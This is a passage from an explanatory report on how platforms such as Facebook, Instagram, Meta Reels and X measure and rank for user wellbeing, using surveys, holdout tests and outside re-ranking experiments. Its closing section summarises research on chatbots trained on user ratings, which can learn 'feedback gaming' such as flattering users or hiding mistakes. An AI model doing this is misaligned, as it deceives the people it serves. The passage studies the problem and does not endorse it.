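Late-night use was a useful guardrail here because comparing actual use at night showed that the campaign had backfired. A team that counted only how many people watched the reminders to the end could have called it a success. The comparison also had to run for weeks, because a test that ended with the campaign would have detected the initial rise but missed the lasting change in people's feeds. The comparison may still have understated the problem, since users outside the promoted group shared parts of the same recommender,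 and what it learned could have affected their recommendations too.

### Less use and better use

Nobody asked the viewers how they slept or felt, so the study can't show whether the campaign harmed them. Luo and colleagues describe the updated feed as a better match for users' tastes. Some people may have enjoyed an extra twenty minutes of videos that suited them while others may have gone to work exhausted, and the logs would look the same for both.

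It is a mistake to count every fall in use as an improvement. A platform could reduce late-night use by making its feed dull after midnight, and some users would move to another app. *Digital Addiction* reports that when people set limits, about half of the time they saved went to apps they had been less likely to limit.

That experiment allows a rough comparison between using an app less and using it the way one wants. The bonus cut use by more than twice as much as the limits did. People who received it scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. But when Allcott and colleagues asked whether smartphones made their lives better or worse, people with the limits gave significantly more positive answers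 than the control group, and people with the bonus did not. Choosing what to cut may help, but the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, so this is weak evidence for a theory of wellbeing.

A late-night measure would be more informative if it accounted for what each person wanted. At three in the morning, a baker may be on a lunch break, a new father may be feeding a baby, and a schoolboy may be missing sleep he needs for an exam. Total minutes don't distinguish between these cases. A platform could instead ask a sample of users in the afternoon when they would like to stop that night, then count the minutes they spend on the app after that time. This would exclude the baker's lunch break but include the schoolboy's use, unless he had already given up on going to bed early.

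## Facebook's ranking signals, from interaction counts to video surveys

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed to improve users' wellbeing. As a proxy for wellbeing it used "meaningful social interactions", a weighted total of the comments, reactions and other exchanges that a post prompted, which it could already count. Facebook had used surveys about individual posts since at least 2016, and it later gave them a larger role in ranking.

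### The case for active use

A month before the change, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who both worked in research at Facebook, argued in *Hard Questions* that passive use, such as scrolling through posts, tends to make people feel worse, while active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts, can make them feel better. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the same reason for the new feed. According to Fortune (2018), he said that reading articles or watching videos, even entertaining or informative ones, may not be as good for people as connecting with those they care about.

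In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned some University of Michigan students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post or chat with friends there. By the end of the day, the readers were in a worse mood than the others, but the comparison can't show whether reading lowered mood or posting and chatting raised it. Facebook had also worked with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University on a study in which people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression. Posting status updates to everyone was not enough to get these benefits, which were larger when people talked to close friends.

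Other studies that Ginsberg and Burke cite don't fit well with the division between active and passive use. People who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, although liking is a form of active use. Stressed students at Cornell felt better about themselves after passively scrolling through their own profiles for five minutes. Wellbeing may depend more on who the other person is and what the posts are about than on whether the use is active.

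Later experience-sampling studies also give the claim little support. The Canadian adolescents felt slightly worse after browsing and no different after posting, and in the large Dutch study browsing had no average association with wellbeing. Neither study randomised participants, so they don't refute the claim, but they give platforms little reason to treat all commenting as good and all reading as bad.

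### Points for comments and reshares

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

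*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes how Facebook used a survey and experiments to set the weights in little more than a month. In the survey, over 69,000 people in five countries said which interactions they found meaningful. In the experiments, the company gave some posts a few more likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
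|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different point values for event replies. A comment counted as "significant" if it had about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

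If the multiplier for friends is 1, a photo of a new baby that gets 60 likes from friends earns 60 points. A news story that gets seven long comments from strangers earns 7 × 30 × 0.3 = 63, whether the comments are condolences or insults. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the documents mention no survey about what people's posts and comments said. Facebook also gave a reshare without added text five times the points of a like, although its survey had found that many users put little value on having their posts reshared.

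The change helped the business for a while by slowing the decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of people who used Facebook each day. But by early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased visits. Its effect on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz saw a research note that recorded more time in the News Feed. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook.

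An internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group held back from it for six months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 industry review by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If half the respondents were in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 SD, so a benefit much larger than that is unlikely. The survey is a fairly direct test of whether ranking by interaction makes people feel better. It is a less direct test of the original research, which favoured one-to-one contact between close friends, because the points system also rewarded arguments.

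### How publishers and parties adapted

Comparing users on the old ranking with users on the new one also misses part of the effect. Publishers write the same posts for everyone, so if they start writing angrier posts to suit the new ranking, both groups will see them.

There is some evidence that this happened. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks,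 and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and domains.

Political parties described a similar effect to Facebook's researchers. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. However, parties that have become more negative have a reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics, but it followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could account for much of it. The parties' claims are more convincing because Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

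Facebook corrected the formula piece by piece. In the spring of 2020, it stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on the comments and shares they were likely to get as users reshared them. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending this change to other posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted the count of these interactions two years earlier as a proxy for wellbeing. Managers were now protecting that count from a change meant to reduce harm, even after their own researchers had warned them about its side effects. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

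*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) dates Facebook's five-to-one weighting of reactions over likes to 2017. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in 2020 it announced internally that it would cut it to zero. According to a planning document seen by Metz, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The cut applied only to the emoji, not to anger expressed in comments.

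### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

A survey can detect that people dislike a post they comment on, which a count of interactions can't. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts would get that rating and tested a feed that demoted them.

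People in the test saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved the weaker version. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

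In this case the survey prediction was part of the target, and visits were a guardrail that limited how strong the demotion could be. The public account gives no figure for the fall in visits. It would be hard to justify turning down a clear improvement to avoid losing one visit in a thousand, but easier if the loss were one in ten. A fall in visits is also ambiguous, because some users may have missed posts they enjoyed and others may have been glad to check Facebook less.

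Facebook asked users whether a post was "good for the world," which does not measure their own wellbeing. Someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still call it bad for the world. Platform staff told the workshop behind the 2024 review that asking this often gives quite different results from asking whether people like a post. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to show that users agreed with demotions the company already wanted to make.

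### From a few answers to a score for every video

Facebook's best-known survey question asks people whether content was worth their time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Facebook, 2019) describes surveys that began that May with links and expanded to photos and videos in August. Gupta (2021) announced more surveys of this kind in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. These are item-level surveys, which ask short questions about one piece of content just after the user has seen it. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used item-level surveys.

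Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in unusual detail in *Retentive Relevance*. They all work at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and tested their survey on a feed of recommended videos.

The platform shows the question at random points in the feed, whether the person watched the video or skipped it, because asking only people who watched to the end would skew the answers in the video's favor. Not everyone replies, so the platform estimates each person's chance of replying from traits such as age, region and activity, and gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't reply. Suppose it prompts 1,000 heavy users, of whom 10% reply, and 1,000 light users, of whom 2% reply. If 70 of the 100 heavy users and 8 of the 20 light users like their video, the raw approval rate is 65%. Counting each heavy user's answer 10 times and each light user's 50 times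 lowers the rate to 55%. That figure is right if the people who replied are typical of their groups, but they may not be, since people who are annoyed with the app may swipe the survey away.

A model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. Its inputs include predictions the platform already makes, such as the chance that a user will like a video, so it takes little compute to run. But these inputs reflect behaviour, so reactions that don't affect what people do are hard to predict. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers.

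A weak prediction can still change a feed considerably. If survey answers follow a bell curve and the system picks the item with the highest predicted answer from 100 candidates, using predictions that have a 0.2 correlation with the actual answers, the chosen item will score about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 SD above average on the survey. This is why platforms use such models, and why the wording of the question matters, since the system will select just as strongly for whatever the question measures.

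Finally, the prediction enters the value formula. In the version that Bakhshi and colleagues tested, p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer:

Final score = usual score + boost − demotion

Boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

Demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with a p of 0.80 gains 0.05, one with a p of 0.20 loses 0.09, and one with a p of 0.50 keeps its usual score. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would get a favourable answer. For demotions, they aimed for 60% to get an unfavourable answer, so the viewer would not have given a bad rating to roughly two in five demoted videos.

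Survey wording also causes problems. Workshop participants said that almost everyone answers 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and that "worth your time" is such a low bar that it hardly separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube addresses this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

### The Reels interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses such a survey on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day it asks a random share of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta had previously guessed people's interests with rules based on their behaviour. When it checked the rules against the survey, their precision was 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches the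 system finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together these rates imply that only about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests, a figure Meta doesn't state. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Out of 1,000 videos, about 393 of them real matches | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match | 369 | 411 |
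| Marked correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. The old way of inferring interests from behaviour was therefore poor, at least when judged by what people said, and asking them was a real improvement. But more than a third of the videos that the new model marks as a match are actually mismatches.

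Meta tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also uses the model to retrieve candidate videos before ranking, so the survey affects which videos are ranked as well as their order.

The rise in ratings is welcome but isn't independent evidence, because Meta used the same question to train the model and judge the result. The rise in engagement is harder to interpret. People may have spent more time on the feed because they enjoyed it more, or because a better match to their tastes made it harder to stop. The latter may have happened at the Chinese short-video company, where bedtime reminders gave the recommender more information about viewers. Meta's main measure of success is retention, or whether people come back to the product after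 a set time, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They call the answer "Retentive Relevance", and they compared it with two existing survey questions by asking all three in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

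To compare the surveys, the researchers started with a baseline model that predicted whether a person would watch videos again the next day. It used the person's activity over the past 28 days, their activity that day, and details of the video. The researchers then added the answers from one survey at a time to the model.

| Survey answer added | Number of answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
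|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. That is not very surprising, since it asks people to predict the same thing the model is built to predict. A woman who is about to delete the app will answer "very unlikely" whatever the video was, so her answer is an excellent predictor of whether she will return but doesn't show which videos she likes.

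A 14-day test on live users was more informative, because the survey answers could help there only by changing the ranking. Visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about three extra visits in every 10,000. Likes rose by 0.169%. Complaints changed more, with reports of content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. (The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as percentage points, but a change in visits per user makes sense only as a percentage.) The results table lists only statistically significant changes, so it may omit measures that didn't change significantly. The fall in complaints is better evidence that users benefited than the rise in visits, since people click "not interested" to remove something they don't want.

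The final version, which appeared at ICWSM 2026, makes narrower claims than the 2025 preprint. The preprint presented the survey as a way to capture long-term satisfaction and align AI systems with users' long-term interests. The final version limits the findings to next-day return and a 14-day test, and acknowledges that they do not establish longer-run value to users. It also corrects two confidence intervals that had not contained their own estimates. The results and the subtitle, "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems", are unchanged. A checklist at the end states that the paper discusses the risk of optimising for retention at the expense of wellbeing, but the body contains no such discussion.

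### Whether people return to what is good for them

Platforms have a reasonable case for using retention. Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the 2024 review, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. A Facebook employee made the same argument in a training video from the time of the 2018 change, warning that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. On this view, a company that plans far enough ahead has to look after its users.

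Some long experiments support this. The 2024 review describes a group of Facebook users whose feeds lacked most of the usual penalties for low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

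These results are good evidence for retention over years but rather bad evidence for it over days. Facebook would have removed its quality penalties if it had judged them by a month's activity. The test of Retentive Relevance lasted two weeks. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also worked on the review, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. Even the long experiments show only that people came to use a cleaner feed more, because they didn't measure whether anyone was better off.

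People also return for reasons other than benefit, and those visits still count towards retention. In the 2020 screen-time experiment, users offered the chance to limit their own use cut it by 16%, which suggests that they hadn't wanted to spend some of that time. Most of the students who used TikTok would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, lose access for a month, but they kept opening it because their friends did.

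A platform that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention can therefore choose the wrong one. Suppose that habit and how much people value the app are unrelated, and that each accounts for half of the variation in whether people return. A question that measured value perfectly would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with returning. The platform would instead pick a question that perfectly measured the intention to return, because its correlation with returning would be 1, even though its correlation with value would be only 0.71. If habit accounted for a quarter of the variation and value for the rest, the chosen question would have a correlation of 0.87 with value.

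The two questions can produce conflicting answers when people regret what they watch. Imagine a man who watches videos every night and wishes he didn't. He might say the last one was "barely" worth his time but that he is "very likely" to come back for more like it, and be right. The system would demote similar videos if it used his first answer and boost them if it used his second.

This doesn't mean that Retentive Relevance mostly measures habit, since people's answers to it had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time. But the "worth your time" answers didn't help predict whether people returned the next day, which somewhat weakens the claim that people return to what they value. If that effect were strong and quick, the answers should have helped at least a little. The question may be too blunt, one video may be too small a part of anyone's reason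 for coming back, or people may return from one day to the next mainly for other reasons.

The review recommends wider use of item-level surveys. Several platforms told its authors that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the authors knew of no clear public evidence when they wrote the review. Meta has since published some evidence for short-term retention. Neither its account of Reels nor the paper on Retentive Relevance reports a measure of wellbeing, and some research assumes that none is needed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for instance, treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction.

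Meta could test the assumption by ranking videos for one group on predicted answers to "worth your time" and for another on predicted intention to return. Some months later, it could ask both groups how they felt and how much of their time on the app they regretted. The Reels test had more than 10 million users, so a response rate of just over 3% would have produced the 320,000 completed surveys needed to detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in mood.

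## Feeds re-ranked by outside researchers and scored on users' experiences

Meta has the data to test whether its rankings improve wellbeing, but outsiders can't make it run the test or publish the result. They can instead ask users to install a browser extension that copies or rearranges the posts in their feeds. One team used this method to find out what people thought of the posts Twitter had chosen for them. Another re-ranked feeds on three platforms for six months and surveyed users about their experiences.

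### Twitter posts rated one by one

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, which is roughly what Twitter would have shown without a ranking algorithm. Participants saw all the posts in random order and reported, for each one, the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

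The table gives the difference between the two feeds in SD. A positive number means a higher rating for the algorithm's posts.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see posts like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers expected the algorithm's posts to make people happier and less angry, since platforms tend to keep changes that bring users back. Readers felt happier (by 0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A platform that measured only happiness would have concluded that its algorithm improved people's mood.

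Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. There is therefore a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want for political posts, but it is hard to see for posts in general, because participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

The political posts chosen by the algorithm also made readers feel worse about the party they opposed, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants reported this seconds after reading each post, so the feeling may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. The Twitter study's participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

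### A feed ranked by stated preference

The researchers used the same ratings to simulate a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each participant had rated roughly twenty posts. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed. If someone wanted six of the posts and was indifferent to eight, the feed would contain those six and four of the eight, picked at random.

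This feed made people feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-based one did. But the method partly produced this result, because the same person answered both questions about the same post within a minute or so, and people rarely ask for more of what has just annoyed them. The simulation also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them, and platforms' predictions from their own surveys about individual items are often weak.

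The simulated feed also had a political drawback. It contained fewer partisan and hostile posts, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one.

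Milli and colleagues then broke ties between posts with the same score by choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. In the example, that would affect which four of the eight indifferent posts made it into the feed. The change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This is promising because hostility was used only to choose between posts that the reader had rated equally. But the simulation had just twenty posts to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and civil posts from the other side may have been scarce, so it can't show how well this would work on a platform with thousands of candidates.

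### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Another approach is to ask people whether something specific has happened to them. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of its users about 22 kinds of bad experience. An internal presentation that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024) describes the survey, known as BEEF after the company's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. An existing survey concentrated on experiences that broke Instagram's rules, and staff wanted the new one to cover other bad experiences too, such as seeing too many advertisements or feeling worse because of other people's posts.

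Each person answered questions about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. Those who reported a problem might then get further questions, such as where on Instagram it had happened, how often, and what they had done about it.

51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five problems in the past week. That figure is a poor measure of harm because an app crash and a sexual advance count equally. The figures for single problems are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to have been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%).

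*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that 13% of users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 26% had a bad experience from witnessing hostility over someone's race, religion or identity. In Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026), nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to.

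In answer to follow-up questions, about 69% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances said it happened in direct messages, and 94% of the advances came from strangers. Re-ranking the feed would have done little about most of these cases. A mood survey might have shown that these users felt worse, but not that Instagram should restrict messages from strangers.

Instagram also used the survey to audit the changes its wellbeing teams made in the first half of 2021, comparing ordinary users with a holdout group that had not received them. Ordinary users were less likely to report upsetting violent images or difficulty posting, but more likely to report worries about their data. The company had planned the sample to detect a difference of one percentage point, which takes about 14,400 answers per group for a problem that affects 10% of users. However, it asked the holdout group only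 about problems its teams were actively working on, so the comparison could not show whether the changes had made other problems worse.

### The Neely index

Instagram's survey became public through a lawsuit, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in a deposition that the company doesn't generally share survey results. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) provides an independent source. The center, at the University of Southern California, repeatedly surveys a nationally representative panel of Americans, with a sample of 1,965, about the platforms they use. It asks whether, on each one, they have recently:

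- experienced something that affected them negatively
- seen content they considered bad for the world
- learned something useful or important
- felt a meaningful connection with other people

X had the highest share of users reporting a negative experience, at more than one in five over 28 days, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*. Over the year it covers, the rate fell by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, which uses data through January 2025, found that bad experiences were mostly steady and that good ones had become more common on some platforms.

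These trends can't show that a platform improved its feed. If the people who have the worst time on Facebook stop using it, the rate among those who remain will fall even if nothing else changes. Comparisons between platforms have a similar problem, since people who follow political arguments on X may differ from people who look for recipes on Pinterest.

The rate also depends on the length of the recall period. Suppose 6% of users have a bad experience in any given week. If they are a random 6% each week, about 22% of users will have had a bad experience after four weeks. If they are the same people every week, the four-week figure will still be 6%. A rate from Instagram's seven-day survey therefore can't be converted into a 28-day rate without knowing how often the same people are affected.

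### Why events may be harder to distort than moods

Mood ratings can shift with people's standards, their expectations or a cheerful clip at the end of a session. Asking people whether a stranger sent them a sexual message gives a more stable answer, because they would have to forget or deny the message to answer differently.

This advantage is greatest when the question describes an event precisely. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the 2021 survey didn't define unwanted advances. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", although Meta now trains its Reels ranking on survey answers. Stone's objection weakens the 13% figure somewhat, because people may disagree about what counts as an advance, or remember one from two weeks ago as more recent. It matters less for a randomised comparison between two versions of Instagram, because both groups would make similar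 mistakes. The Neely question about being "affected negatively" is much vaguer than any question about messages, so it probably shares more of the weaknesses of a mood survey.

A company could still lower the number of reported events without making users better off overall. For example, it could make comments harder to find, which would prevent some bullying but also a good deal of friendly conversation. The two positive questions in the Neely index are a partial safeguard, because losing friendly conversation should lower the number of meaningful connections users report. Instagram's 22 questions were all about problems, so they would not detect that loss.

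Event questions also miss harm that isn't a distinct event, so a student who loses an hour of sleep every night to pleasant videos may have nothing to report. Yes-or-no answers don't distinguish one insult from fifty, although Instagram corrected for this with a follow-up question about frequency. Political posts ranked 12th of the 22 problems by the share of people who reported seeing too many of them, but 7th once staff multiplied that share by how often it happened.

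### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the Neely questions to judge new rankings. They mainly aimed to reduce affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. They ran a competition for ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested all five on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X.

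When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension sent the text of the first batch of posts to the researchers' server. The server changed the feed and returned it after half a second. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so a slower page can't explain any difference between the groups.

| Method | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
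| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
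| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, making up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day |

Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the November election, and shortly before the January inauguration. The researchers had planned to pool the results for the five methods, and the pooled results showed a 0.027 SD reduction in polarisation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth.

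But people reported worse experiences. An index combining their answers to the four Neely questions, which asked about the previous two weeks, fell by 0.038 SD. In the table below, lower numbers mean less polarisation but worse experiences.

| Method | Polarisation (SD) | Experience on the Neely index (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All five pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | No significant change |
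| Challenging Stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

Time on the platforms barely changed, so engagement measures alone would have shown almost no difference between the re-ranked feeds and the originals. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

### Why experiences got worse

Stray and colleagues don't know why Add News and Challenging Stereotypes made people's experiences worse, but they suggest some reasons. Bad news can put people in a bad mood, and posts that contradict what someone believes can be unpleasant to read. The two methods may also have removed posts that people valued. That last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes but not Add News, which pushed some posts further down without removing any. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that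 it hadn't really tested the rankings on users and improved them beforehand, as a platform would.

The Twitter audit makes the second explanation more plausible, because people chose fewer posts from the other political side when they could choose. Challenging Stereotypes showed its users political posts selected to surprise them, often from accounts they didn't follow. Ranking by stated preference would probably have removed many of those posts.

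The index combines two questions about good experiences with two about bad ones, which makes it hard to tell what got worse. It would fall if people learned less, felt less connected or saw more that upset them. The paper's abstract describes the result as more negative experiences, and the main text as a drop in positive ones. An early plan, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, listed only the questions about connection and being affected negatively under wellbeing. It listed the other two, about useful information and content that is bad for the world, under information. Add News could have lowered the index by showing people reports of a war, which they might call bad for the world and still be glad to have read. Separate results for the four questions would show whether that happened.

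### No measurable change in wellbeing

The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire with five statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". They found no significant effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The Neely result, with a p-value below 0.01, implies a standard error of no more than about 0.015 SD. If the wellbeing estimate was about that precise, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.04 SD, two thirds of the effect of leaving Facebook.

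Short surveys in the feed didn't detect a change either. Once a week, participants saw one of five questions, including whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. None of the answers differed significantly between the groups, and Stray and colleagues suspect that too few people replied. The question about emotions also covered a whole day's reading, so it may have missed brief anger that the Twitter audit could detect by asking about one post at a time.

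The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones continued to show the platforms' usual feeds. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. Most social media use happens on phones, so Stray and colleagues expect a platform could reduce polarisation by more than they did. They also expect people who become less hostile to share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists to adapt what they write to the new ranking. These expectations are reasonable, but any slight harm the extension did to users' experience may also be larger if their feeds change on every device.

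Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and completed the first survey, only 5,700 completed the survey before the election and 3,739 the last one. Some were confused about when they would be paid, which may be why so many uninstalled the extension immediately. People dropped out at similar rates in the treatment and control groups, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had left each group. Serious bias is therefore less likely, but the results may not hold for people who wouldn't keep such an extension for months. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

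Even with these limits, the experiment shows how much a platform's decision could depend on its choice of guardrail. A platform that wanted to reduce polarisation but blocked any change that significantly worsened wellbeing would have approved Add News using the WHO-5 and rejected it using the Neely index. Rejecting it might have been a mistake if people were unhappier because they were better informed, but Add News didn't significantly improve their scores on a quiz about recent news. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic would have passed on both wellbeing measures and reduced polarisation by nearly as much. It looks like the better choice, although the experiment was too small to establish whether the methods differed in their effect on polarisation.

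## Chatbots trained on approval and session length

A recommender chooses among existing posts and videos, while a chatbot writes a reply for the same person who will rate it, after reading what that person has said about themselves. When Facebook's feed rewarded comments, publishers had to notice this and change what they wrote. Training can change a chatbot's replies directly, because wording that earns good ratings becomes more likely in the next version.

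A chatbot's ratings can rise because its replies improve, or because they change the user's judgement, for instance by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the second route feedback gaming, meaning that a system earns good ratings in ways that don't benefit the person giving them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that any system rewarded for people's reactions may have an incentive to influence those people, especially if influencing them is easy, but that it won't necessarily act on that incentive.

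### From a heart to a reward

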